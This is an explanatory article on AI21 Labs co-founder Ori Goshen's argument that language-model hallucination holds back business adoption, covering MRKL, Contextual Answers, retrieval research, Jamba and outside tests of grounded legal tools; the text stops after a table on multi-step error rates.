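# Ori Goshen on hallucination as the main barrier to business use of language models

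## The claim and the first remedies, 2022 to spring 2023

Ori Goshen is co-founder and co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that built large language models (programs that learn to write by training on vast amounts of text) and sold them to businesses. Goshen has argued for years that companies hold back from using these models mainly because they state false things with confidence. He proposes tying answers to trusted sources, narrowing the task and checking the output.

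Goshen served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main signals intelligence division (Kahn, 2020, *Startup cofounded by A.I. heavy hitters debuts editing tool*). He then worked at Fring, an early app for free internet calls, and started a data analytics company, as he recounts in Pitango's *Founder Story* (2025). In 2017 he founded AI21 with Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence at Stanford, and Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who also runs the driver-assistance company Mobileye. "Yoav and Amnon are scientists and I'm not," he said in Walden Catalyst's *Founder Spotlight*, a profile by one of AI21's investors. In October 2020 the company released its first product, Wordtune, a writing assistant that rewrites sentences to change their length or tone. It released the language model Jurassic-1 in August 2021 and Jurassic-2 in March 2023.

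### Why a language model states false things

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This training does not attach sources to the model's output or, by itself, make the model stop when the training text lacked the answer. TechTalks' *AI21 Labs’ mission to make large language models get their facts right* (2023), based on an interview with AI21's chief scientist Yoav Levine, gives the example "Ludwig van Beethoven was born in". The model will probably complete the sentence correctly if the birthplace appeared in its training text. Otherwise it will still complete the sentence, probably with the wrong place, and the result will read just as smoothly.

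The usual name for this is hallucination, though O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, also lists "confabulation" and "just plain making things up". The term covers any fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. These two faults can occur separately. A model summarising a contract may add a clause that is common in contracts but missing from this one, while another may accurately repeat a web page that is wrong.

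Grounding means basing a model's answer on identified source text, so that a reader can check it. One method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In the Beethoven case, a search program would find an encyclopedia article on the composer, and the model would complete the sentence with that article included in its input. Levine's group at AI21 placed the retrieved document ahead of the text and left the model unchanged. TechTalks reports gains equal to those from doubling or tripling the model's size. Larger models also hallucinated, so the method was an improvement that did not eliminate the problem. The search can return the wrong article, and even when it returns the right one, the model can misstate its contents.

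### The argument and its two forms

Put together from what Goshen and his company have said over the years, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models hallucinate, and the wording of an answer gives no sign of whether it is true.
2. In much business work a wrong answer costs far more than a right one earns.
3. Companies will not put a system into production, meaning regular use in their real operations, if its errors cost more than its right answers bring in.
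4. No other obstacle, such as price, data security or the labour of connecting a model to existing software, holds companies back as much.

Goshen said in 2024 that unreliability is the main barrier to business use of language models, but his confirmed remarks up to spring 2023 go no further than the weaker claim that it is one barrier. The weaker claim follows if models make errors, the errors are expensive and companies take that expense into account. The stronger claim also requires a comparison with other obstacles, so evidence about hallucination alone cannot establish it.

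The accuracy a company needs from a system depends on how much an error costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a right answer earns the company b, a wrong one costs it L, and the share of right answers is p. The average value of an answer is then pb − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(b + L). If b is $5 and L is $100, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95.2%. A system that is right nine times in ten would fall short, earning $450 and losing $1,000 over a hundred answers. If a mistake costs only $1, the threshold falls to about 16.7% and the same system is well worth having.

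So the argument is strong for some jobs and very weak for others. Advice to a bank's client is probably close to the $100 case, and a draft product description that an editor will read before publication is close to the $1 case. Checking also changes the calculation. If a reviewer can catch every error for $1 per answer, the 90% system goes from losing $5.50 per answer to earning $3.50. A remedy can therefore raise accuracy or make checking cheaper, and AI21 tried both.

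### MRKL and Jurassic-X

In April 2022, AI21 introduced MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, in an attempt to improve accuracy. Jurassic-X was the first working version. The idea dated back to at least 2020, when Shoham told Kahn that AI21's system combined a neural network with a graph of words and their meanings, an older style of artificial intelligence.

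Shoham also made the public case for MRKL. He explained in Calcalist's *AI21 Labs announces new system to help with language models* that a language model cannot keep up with exchange rates or weather forecasts once its training has ended. The technical paper, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), has seventeen authors, including Shoham and Shashua but not Goshen. No statement by Goshen from 2022 that unreliability keeps businesses away has been confirmed. The closest is a remark in Walden Catalyst's undated profile, from about mid-2022, that public demonstrations show what AI can do "but also its limitations". The 2022 argument is therefore best credited to the company.

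Karpas and colleagues attributed the errors to two weaknesses of language models: they lack access to private records, such as a company's client list, and to information newer than their training text, and they are poor at exact calculation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and AI21's own Jurassic-1 both did well at adding two-digit numbers but confidently gave nonsensical answers with four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues did not think training an ever larger model on everything would solve the problem, since adding a new task would mean retraining on the whole set.

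Their alternative was to surround the language model with other programs, which they called experts. A question passes through the system in this order:

1. A router, itself a specialised neural network, reads the question and picks the module best suited to it.
2. If the module is a calculator, a currency converter or a database, the router extracts from the sentence the exact inputs that the module needs.
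3. The module returns its result, which goes to the user or on to another module.
4. If no module fits, the router sends the question to the general language model.

There were 55 such modules at launch, Shoham said in *What an A.I. ‘Miracle’ says about the future of business technology* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022). For open questions of fact, Jurassic-X used a form of retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, one program picked out Wikipedia articles, another searched them for relevant passages, and Jurassic-1 then answered using those passages. AI21 was also aiming at business buyers. VentureBeat reported in April 2022 that AI21 claimed a company could plug in its own database and query it in ordinary language.

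Karpas and colleagues call the last step in the sequence a "safe fallback". It is safe in that the user always gets a reply, but that reply comes from the component whose errors the design was meant to avoid. The design therefore protects against those errors only when a module can handle the question.

The paper's experiments test one step in this process, passing a problem from an English sentence to the calculator. The researchers left a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) unchanged and trained only ten artificial tokens placed before the input, a method called prompt tuning. For the best-known test, they trained the tokens on 40 pairs of one-digit numbers in questions such as "How much is 5 plus 3?" They then tested the system on the 41 remaining one-digit pairs and on 50 random problems at each length from two to nine digits.

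Jurassic-X scored 100% on addition at every length, and on multiplication at every length except six digits, where it scored 98%. According to OpenAI's published results, which Karpas and colleagues quote, GPT-3 without a calculator scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.4% on three digits, 25.5% on four and 9.3% on five.

The contrast is real but makes Jurassic-X look slightly better than it was. Long sums are no harder for a calculator than short ones, so Jurassic-X only had to learn to copy out two numbers and an operation, and a nine-digit number in figures is not much harder to copy than a one-digit number. The same paper reports several harder tests, which changed the kind of problem or its wording.

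| Training problems | Test problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit addition, in figures | Nine-digit addition, in figures | 100% |
| Numbers written as words | Numbers written in figures | 98.7% |
| Numbers written in figures | Numbers written as words | 15.6% |
| Addition | Subtraction | 96% |
| Addition | Division | 47.7% |
| Single operations | "The sum of A and the product of B and C" | 1% |

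Broader training fixed some of this. A system that had seen numbers written as words in training read them correctly 98.8% of the time. Karpas and colleagues reasonably conclude that each module needs its own training and rigorous testing, and that the effort is often manageable. When the router extracts the wrong numbers, the calculator returns an exact answer to the wrong problem. This is awkward for a business because the answer looks as trustworthy as a correct one.

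The paper also defers discussion of how the router chooses a module, and it includes no test of factual questions. Its evidence supports the claim that a language model with a calculator does arithmetic more reliably than GPT-3 did without one. It does not show whether Jurassic-X stated fewer falsehoods about the world, and at least one outside analyst doubted that it did.

### Criticism in 2022

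Andy Thurai of Constellation Research saw promise in the design. If it proved reliable, he said in SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs nabs $64M in funding to advance natural language processing* (2022), a company could use one such system instead of separate ones for chatbots, translation and call centres. But he also said that Jurassic-X had so far been less accurate than GPT-3 in many tests, and that AI21 offered no way to audit its training data. The article does not name the tests, so it is hard to compare his claim about accuracy with the arithmetic results. Both could be true, since a system can be good at arithmetic and still do worse on other tasks.

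AI21's most visible accuracy problem came from a publicity project. In June 2022 the company released "Ask Ruth Bader Ginsburg", a chatbot that answered questions in the manner of the late US Supreme Court justice, drawing on some 600,000 words of her opinions, interviews and speeches. Paul Schiff Berman, a former Ginsburg clerk, asked it a simple legal question and was unimpressed. AI21's marketing chief, Eran Yacobovitch, more or less agreed, calling the bot "a fun demo, not a product" in Business Insider's *An AI bot tried to emulate Ruth Bader Ginsburg's thinking* (2022).

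Gizmodo's *Somewhat Irreverent Bader-Bot Can Tell You if You're Notorious Enough* asked the bot about a Texas law that would let users sue social media companies for moderating their posts. The bot answered that there should be no right to sue because people may use the internet as they choose, but that reason supports the law more than it counts against it.

In *Import AI 296*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2022) objected that a system making fuzzy predictions was "presented as an Oracle". AI21 did warn on its website that answers could be inaccurate, and Shoham told VentureBeat that part of the purpose was to show the limits of current AI.

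The bot was probably not a failure of MRKL. TechTarget's *AI21 secures $64M in funding as NLP market grows* and SiliconANGLE both say that Jurassic-X powered it, but AI21's own website, quoted in Mediaite's *‘2000 Mules Is a Very Good Movie’*, says that the company trained Jurassic-1 on Ginsburg's words. If AI21's account is right, the bot was a plain language model with no calculator or database behind it, so its mistakes are examples of the problem AI21 was describing, not evidence about whether its remedy worked.

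### Wordtune Spices and Goshen's early statements

On 17 January 2023, AI21 released Wordtune Spices, an addition to its writing assistant meant to make generated text easier to check. A writer picked one of twelve cues, such as an analogy, a joke or a statistic, and Spices proposed a sentence to add. For facts, it linked to the source. The Jerusalem Post reported that AI21's team called missing sources and factual errors the "Achilles' heel" of machine-written text.

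Goshen explained how Spices worked in TechTarget's *AI21 intros text-generating AI capability that cites sources*. It searched for web pages on the writer's topic, ranked them by relevance and generated text from them with a link to the source. Brian Burke, an analyst at Gartner, worried that tracing sources would make already huge models much larger. Goshen replied that model size was irrelevant because the facts came from the retrieved pages.

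Goshen said of the reliability of those pages, "We leave the judgment to the user." Spices gave a NoCamels reporter the statistic that 86 per cent of chief executives regarded AI as mainstream technology in their offices, with a link to an industry association's website. The link makes it easier for a writer to confirm that the association published the figure, but the writer still has to find out whether the survey behind it was any good. William McKeon-White of Forrester Research wondered in the same TechTarget article whether users could choose which types of source to draw on.

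Goshen's earliest confirmed statement on reliability also dates from the launch. He told TechCrunch that for AI systems to become useful, "they need to be robust, reliable and explainable". The investor Walden Catalyst reposted the article as *AI21 Labs intros an AI writing assistant that cites its sources*. Goshen treated reliability as a condition of usefulness, but in this statement he did not rank it against other obstacles or mention businesses in particular.

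Goshen connected reliability to business use that March, when AI21 released Jurassic-2. VentureBeat paraphrased him as saying that language models had to be more reliable to be applied productively at work. His reason was much like the one in the MRKL paper, that people learn arithmetic from rules and a purely statistical system does not learn it well from examples. Yet nearly a year after announcing MRKL, its main remedy, AI21 put its main model on sale without it. Goshen hinted only that later models would carry MRKL's spirit forward. Udi Karpas, a squad director at AI21, said in The Jerusalem Post's *New language model to tackle AI misinformation released by AI21 Labs* that fluent output "can be plain wrong".

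Alongside Jurassic-2, AI21 released five early task-specific models, which are language models trained and packaged for one job, such as summarising or correcting grammar. In *Tel Aviv startup rolls out new advanced AI language model* (Wrobel, 2023), Goshen said such models gave better results in tests than general ones, though the article includes no figures. He gave the example of an online retailer generating product descriptions "with a human in the loop", a job where errors do little harm and someone is already checking the output.

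In April 2023 Amazon announced that it would offer AI21's models through its cloud service. Around that time, Goshen told the Israeli newspaper Calcalist that rival tools had already made embarrassing mistakes, whereas AI21's model would always attach the source to its information. According to the article, *AI21 Labs*, this should prevent the model from writing whole essays about things that never happened. That overstates what Spices could do, because a link makes an invented claim easier to catch but does not stop a model from misreporting the page it cites.

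The other interview, Calcalist's *Goshen's gospel*, fits badly with the strong form of his argument. Goshen described tens if not hundreds of organisations rushing to adopt the technology, and said that every chief executive had ordered an AI project for the next quarter. He called it "a phase of massive experimentation", so companies could have been eager to try the models but still unwilling to rely on them. But when he explained what Amazon's service would make easier, he talked about other obstacles, the complexity of using an outside supplier and information security, and did not say that hallucination outweighed them.

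He did mention reliability when discussing finance, where he said AI21 was already working with large clients. Their analysts, he said, could ask a question and get "a reliable answer" drawn from their own firm's research. A bank's research archive is much smaller and better known than the web pages Spices draws on. In July 2023, AI21 began selling a product called Contextual Answers, which answers questions from a client's own documents in this way.

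## Contextual Answers: restricting a model to a company's documents, 2023 to early 2024

Contextual Answers, launched on 19 July 2023, combined a search program with a language model. A client loaded its own files, such as help pages, staff policies or financial reports, and the service answered questions from those files alone. The client therefore chose the sources in advance, unlike with Wordtune Spices, which had drawn on the open web and left users to judge the pages it found. Early customers included Clarivate, an information company that used the service in its library products, and One Zero, a digital bank that Shashua also founded.

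### From upload to answer

AI21 explained the process in its launch post, *Introducing Contextual Answers*, and in a later guide for programmers, *Contextual Answers (RAG Engine)*:

1. The client uploads files and can attach labels to them, such as "hr".
2. A user asks a question. A search program looks through the whole library, or only the files with a chosen label, and picks the passages that seem most relevant.
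3. A language model receives the question with those passages and writes an answer. AI21 designed it to use nothing else it had learned in training.
4. The service returns the answer with a list of the files and sentences behind it.
5. If the documents do not contain the answer, the service returns an empty one and marks the question as unanswered. The client's own software decides what to show the user.

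The usual term for this refusal is abstention. AI21 does not explain in either text how it splits files into passages, how many passages the model receives or how the service decides that an answer is missing. It is also unclear which model wrote the answers. AI21 elsewhere described a task-specific model for question answering, but in the guide it mentions only "the latest foundation model", which would normally mean a general one.

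In the guide's example, an employee asks how many days people can work from home in the US, and the service correctly replies that the limit is two days a week. It lists two sources, the US staff handbook and the UK one. The extra source does no harm because the two countries have the same rule. If the UK limit had been three days, the model would have received two figures and could have picked the wrong one. A client can avoid this by restricting the search to US files, but someone has to label the files first.

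AI21's product page, *Question Answering AI That's Grounded in Your Organization's Knowledge*, promised that the service would understand a question "no matter how it's phrased", but *Troubleshooting Task Specific Models* advised existing clients to ask one short question at a time. The answer should appear directly in the text, without the model having to infer it. Clients with ten years of reports in the library should ask about the first quarter of 2023 rather than "last quarter". Badly converted PDFs and tables could also cause errors.

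AI21 advised clients to start with a test of ten or more questions, including some that the documents could not answer, and to have people check the results. Ten questions is a very small test, because a system that errs 10% of the time still has about a 35% chance of answering them all correctly. With the earlier figures of a $5 gain for a right answer and a $100 loss for a wrong one, a system breaks even when it is right about 95.2% of the time. To be 95% confident that a system meets that rate, a client would need about 61 correct answers in a row.

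### The research on retrieval

AI21's researchers published much more about retrieval than the company did about the product. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account of the work that TechTalks described. Its authors include Shoham and Shashua, but not Goshen.

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

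p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Ram and colleagues changed only what comes before each token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | [R(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁); x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁])

R is the passage that a search program returns for the text so far, and the semicolon means the passage goes in front of that text. The method does not change the model, so it works even with one that a customer can only reach over the internet. To save computing time, the researchers searched once every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. A simple search program that matches words worked better than three neural ones.

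The researchers measured the effect mainly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, retrieval cut the perplexity of a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from 26.3 to 21.5, slightly better than the 22.0 of a version more than twice its size. When they trained a second program to choose among the top 16 passages, perplexity fell to 19.7, just below the 20.0 of a version with 1.5 billion parameters. The gain was much smaller for Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, a stronger model, which improved from 6.3 to 6.1.

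Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its statements are true. The paper's question-answering test is closer to what a business would care about. With two retrieved passages, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score rose from 12.0% to 31.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 54.8% to 60.1% on a trivia set. The scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, so some answers marked wrong were probably right but worded differently.

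The test did not measure whether the models could recognise when their passages did not answer a question. Contextual Answers had to do this, and its model was supposedly built for it, so the paper supports the general method but is weak evidence about the product's accuracy.

### Goshen's case for narrow models

Goshen made much of his public case for narrow models in 2023 alongside AI21's fundraising. The company announced $155 million in August and raised the round's total to $208 million in November, at a valuation of $1.4 billion. In the August announcement (AI21 Labs, 2023), Goshen and Shoham said jointly that their technology provided the "robustness, predictability and explainability" that businesses required.

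In the November release *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023), Goshen said the money would help to spread the idea that "one size doesn't fit all". He cited better value and lower cost, and did not mention false statements. In its own text in the release, AI21 argued that buyers of general models pay for abilities they do not need and also suffer hallucinations, which it blamed on a "lack of focus" in the models' design.

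The release contains no measurements to support this, though the idea is plausible. A model with one job gets predictable input, and its maker can train it to return nothing when a passage lacks the answer. But much of the benefit then comes from the training and the surrounding software, and a developer could add much of that to a general model.

Shoham made the reliability argument more bluntly that September in a VentureBeat interview, *AI21 Labs co-founder says we usually win when competing with OpenAI*. He said a system that is brilliant 95% of the time and "garbage" the other 5% leaves a business "dead in the water", and that task-specific models were "what really sells". If a correct answer earns $5 and a wrong one costs $100, his 95% system would lose money, though only $25 over a hundred answers. If a wrong answer cost $50, it would earn $225, so his claim holds only when mistakes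 are expensive enough.

In an October 2023 interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI for next-gen cloud* (2023), Goshen gave a broader list of obstacles. He said most companies were still experimenting and had to deal with security, cost and reliability to get from demonstrations to production. He did not rank reliability above the other two. He warned that outsiders might extract a company's data from a model customised on it, and said that a system affordable in a small trial might not be affordable at full scale.

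AI21's launch post in July listed similar barriers. Citing a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, the company wrote that businesses struggled with cost, complexity and models that gave wrong answers because they lacked the businesses' own data. This supports Goshen's weaker claim that hallucination is one barrier among several, but not his stronger claim that it is the main one.

### What AI21 promised

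AI21's claims about accuracy varied between texts. It released launch publicity with a headline describing an engine that "Eliminates Hallucinations". In the announcement itself, AI21 Labs (2023) said it had engineered the service "to only return fully accurate, relevant answers" from the client's documents. The company was more careful in its launch post, where it said answers were "designed to" avoid hallucinations, and on the product page it promised only to minimise them.

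SiliconANGLE's *AI21 Labs announces a plug-and-play tool that promises to fix AI hallucinations* (2023) reported that Contextual Answers would "forever banish the plague" of hallucinations. Two weeks later, O'Brien reported that experts were starting to doubt that hallucinations would ever go away. In his launch statement, Goshen predicted that companies would get smarter about how to use AI and would "embrace the right tools", but he made no promise about accuracy.

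A seller of such a system could guarantee at least three different things:

- Every answer comes from the client's documents.
- Every answer is true.
- The share of wrong answers stays below a stated figure.

The product page's phrase "100% based on your company's proprietary data" describes only where the answers come from. AI21 used "fully accurate" to mean that answers match the source documents, so an answer can still be false if a document is wrong. Georgios Tsatsaronis, a data science executive at the publisher Elsevier, similarly says in *Preventing AI hallucinations in our research and health tools* that an answer can be faithful to its sources and still "factually completely incorrect".

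AI21 Labs' instructions for a version of Contextual Answers that reads a single supplied text include an example about the US economy. The service was given a passage and asked whether the economy shrank after the Omicron variant of Covid-19 arrived. It answered no, because the economy had grown 7% in 2021 despite Omicron. The passage does give that figure, but Omicron reached the United States only in December 2021, so growth over the whole year is almost no evidence about what came afterwards, and it would have been better to decline to answer. US output fell in the first quarter of 2022.

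AI21's launch material and guides for Contextual Answers gave no maximum error rate and offered no compensation for wrong answers. The company's general terms of use provide its materials "as is" and without any guarantee, according to ConductAtlas' *As-Is Disclaimer of All Warranties*. That record dates from 2026, so the 2023 terms may have been different, and large clients may have negotiated their own. Goshen later moved closer to a numerical promise when he told Globes, in *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system*, that AI21's next system would show how reliable each answer was.

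### What a refusal is worth

Declining to answer some questions can make an unreliable system profitable without adding to the model's knowledge. With the earlier figures, a system that answers 100 questions with 10 errors loses $550. Assume for now that declining costs nothing. If the system declines 30 of the questions and makes only one error in the other 70, it earns $345 and loses $100, for a gain of $245.

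If the second system is the first with an option to refuse, its 30 refusals blocked nine wrong answers and 21 right ones, so the company gave up $105 to avoid $900 in losses. This works only because the refusals caught most of the wrong answers. If the system had refused 30 questions at random, about seven errors would have remained among the other 70, and the company would have lost $385.

A refusal also costs money, because an employee must find the answer elsewhere or a customer must wait for a person. At a little over $8 per refusal, the $245 gain disappears. As long as a refusal costs less than $26.50, though, the cautious system is still better than the one that always answers. A bank could reasonably accept many refusals, but an online shop whose mistakes cost little would probably prefer an answer every time.

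### AI21's own test

In June 2024, AI21 published *AI21's Contextual Answers Outperforms Leading Foundation Models on Question Answering Tasks*, a test of how well its model recognised questions it should decline. The company drew 1,000 questions at random from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading test in which each question comes with a passage. For half of them, the passage did not contain the answer. AI21 compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

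AI21 used three measures. The first was SQuAD's standard score, which compares each answer with a short reference answer and also credits correct refusals. The second assessed refusals alone, using precision, the share of a model's refusals that were justified, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. If a model declined 450 questions, including 430 of the 500 that had no answer, its precision would be 95.6% and its recall 86%. It would have refused 20 answerable questions and made up answers to 70 unanswerable ones. The third measure was how closely an answer kept to the question, whether or not it was correct.

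AI21 reported that Contextual Answers did best on all three. It presented the scores as charts, with no figures in the text, so the size of its lead is hard to state. AI21 was also selling the product, and the comparison left out Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model.

The test also suited a narrow model in some ways. SQuAD's scoring favours short answers over the fuller sentences chat models tend to write, and AI21 acknowledged that recognising all of its rivals' refusals took extensive manual work. More importantly, every question came with its passage already chosen, so the test did not cover the search step. The result may well show only that AI21's model was good at reading a passage and declining to answer when it should.

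### An outside test of legal research tools

The best independent evidence from the period concerns other companies' products. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools that combined a language model with retrieval: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. Both companies had made promises much like AI21's. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

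The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. The questions covered general legal research, rules that vary by place or time, simple facts about cases, and false premises. People with legal training scored every response by hand. A fourth scorer independently rechecked 48 responses and agreed with the original verdict 85.4% of the time.

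Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI on about 20%. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

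Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to 62% of the questions, partly because it searched only a limited set of articles by the company's own lawyers. Yet nearly half of its remaining responses were hallucinated. Like the system in the abstention example that declines at random, it refused often without eliminating most of its errors. When incomplete responses are also excluded for Lexis+ AI, it was right about 79% of the time, still far below the 95.2% that a business would need if each mistake costs $100.

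These rates do not apply directly to Contextual Answers. The questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues say they were not estimating how often lawyers encounter errors in ordinary use. Finding the right source is also harder in law than in a staff handbook, because later rulings overturn earlier ones and courts in different places disagree. The test ran between March and May 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. Still, the test showed that grounding had not eliminated hallucinations in those products, despite their sellers' claims, and AI21 was also marketing its own service for legal work.

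### How grounded answers still go wrong

The legal tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could often work out what caused an error. They estimated how many of each tool's hallucinated responses involved each cause, and some responses had more than one.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant source | 47% | 20% | 34% |
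| Source did not apply or was out of date | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly about the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search can fail because two passages look alike but mean different things. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Other questions need facts from several documents, a problem that Guy Becker, a product manager at AI21, discussed in *Building Enterprise RAG* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast YAAP. He also said that the way a system splits and searches documents has to be adapted to each use, which fits poorly with AI21's 2023 description of Contextual Answers as "plug-and-play".

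An out-of-date source can lead to a wrong answer even when the search and the model both work as intended. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the US Supreme Court had already overruled, and it linked to a real case that described the old standard. A company would have the same problem if it left last year's refund policy in the library next to the new one. The surest remedy is for someone to remove the old file, though a better model might notice the dates.

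Misreading was the most common problem in Westlaw's tool. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the tool's answer was that the court had recognised players' full rights in the things they created. The retrieved passage was relevant, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Allowing a model to decline when it finds no answer does little to prevent this error, because the passage does appear to contain one. The citation can make the error harder to catch, since a user who clicks on it finds a real case on the right subject. Someone has to compare the answer with the passage to discover the mistake.

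## From better models to checked systems, 2024 to 2025

Goshen stated the strong form of his argument most clearly in a September 2024 talk at Calcalist's AI conference. He cited an Amazon report that only 6% of organisations had generative AI in production. "The main reason is that the technology is still not reliable enough," he said, according to CTech's *Not just another scaled-up model*. He meant both hallucinations and basic logical errors, such as a wrong answer to a multiplication problem that a model presents as correct.

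Besides hallucination, Goshen listed three other barriers to business use. Where errors are costly, companies expected a system to explain its answers. The transformer, the design behind most language models, was inefficient and had changed little in seven years. Companies were also reluctant to upload trade secrets and contracts to cloud services.

The ranking is Goshen's own judgement. The 6% figure, from Amazon Web Services' *CDO Agenda 2024*, does not show whether unreliability, cost or data security stopped the other 94%. The barriers also overlap, since a bank wants an explanation largely because the answer may be wrong. Data security is more clearly separate, because even a perfectly accurate model is no use to a company that will not send it any documents.

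Goshen offered two remedies in the talk: models that can handle very long inputs, and larger systems built around the models. AI21 already sold a long-input model, Jamba 1.5.

### Jamba and long inputs

AI21 released the first Jamba in March 2024 and Jamba 1.5 that August. Its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 256,000 tokens, or up to 800 pages according to Contrary Research.

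A transformer needs much more computation for long inputs because it compares each token with all the tokens before it, in a step called attention. Doubling the input roughly quadruples the comparisons. In Amplify Partners' *How AI21 Labs Builds Frontier Models For The Enterprise* (2025), Goshen gave this as the reason transformers scale badly. The model also stores data about every earlier token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this data takes up 80 gigabytes at 256,000 tokens, which was the entire memory of a top AI chip at the time.

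Jamba replaces most of the attention layers with Mamba layers, a type of state-space model. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, h, and updates it with each new token, x. In simplified form:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

A determines how much of the old summary to keep and B how much of the new token to add, and both depend on the token itself. Each update takes the same amount of work however long the text is, so doubling the input doubles the work. But a summary of 800 pages has to fit in the same space as a summary of one, so details can get lost. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Jamba* that Mamba models still performed worse than transformers of similar size.

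They solved this by using one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The attention layers can access the exact wording of earlier text, while the Mamba layers do most of the processing with fewer computing resources. According to *Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, 2024), the large version of the model needs 9 gigabytes for its attention store at full context length, compared with 88 for Mistral Large 2.

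This deals directly with the inefficiency Goshen complained about. A longer context window might also reduce hallucination, because a model that can read a whole contract does not need a search program to find the right clause, and failed searches had contributed to many of the legal tools' errors. But a large company's archive runs to far more than 800 pages, so something still has to choose the documents. A long input also does not fix out-of-date sources, and a model can misread a passage even when it has the whole document.

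### Whether Jamba hallucinated less

Goshen told the conference that Jamba "generates fewer hallucinations", but CTech's report does not include a figure or the names of the models he was comparing it with. AI21's researchers ran several related tests in the paper on Jamba 1.5, but they did not test this claim directly.

The most favourable test is RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding a planted statement in a long text. Jamba 1.5 Large scored 96.7% on inputs of 4,000 tokens and 93.9% at 256,000. Mistral Large 2 fell from 96.2% to 23.7% at 128,000 tokens, the longest input it accepted. So Jamba could use its long context window, which many models could not. But RULER measures whether a model finds information that is in the text, and a model that does this well can still invent an answer when the information is missing.

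The other results in *Jamba-1.5* are mixed. On open questions about long novels, Jamba 1.5 Large scored 34.9, slightly below Llama 3.1 70B at 36.7. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Jamba scored 58.3, between Llama's 60.7 and Mistral Large 2's 50.4. TruthfulQA gives the model no documents to read, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do the work Goshen had in mind.

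The closest thing to an outside test covers a later version, Jamba 1.6 Large. Vectara, which makes software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a table of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise short documents. Jamba 1.6 Large did so in 2.3% of its summaries, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and 2.4% for o1. These differences are small, and another program detects the unsupported claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe the table in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* and acknowledge that such detectors have limitations.

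Short summaries do not test Jamba's main strength, so the table does not rule out an advantage on long documents. But none of these results shows that Jamba hallucinated less than its rivals. Shoham made a stronger claim than Goshen, and Contrary Research quotes him describing "almost zero errors" among organisations using Jamba. His example was Shashua's bank, One Zero, but the quotation includes no error count.

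### Errors over many steps

Goshen's other remedy was to stop relying on a single model. He told SiliconANGLE in October 2023 that companies would combine specialised models under an "orchestration layer", software that manages the models and tries to limit their mistakes. In his December 2024 Calcalist column, *A future beyond models*, he called these "compound AI systems" and said they would combine several models with search engines, databases and a program to check the results. Much of this repeated MRKL, with more emphasis on checking.

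In February 2025 Goshen wrote another column for Calcalist, *From hype to maturity*, about that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. He named the "biggest hurdle" to adoption as "Accuracy and reliability in multi-step workflows". His focus had moved from single false statements to errors in long tasks. Companies were becoming interested in agents, systems in which a model carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other tools. An agent preparing a financial report might find the filings, extract the figures, calculate the ratios and write the text, and an early error can make every later step wrong.

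If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, all n of them succeed with probability pⁿ. The chance of a fully correct result falls quickly:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

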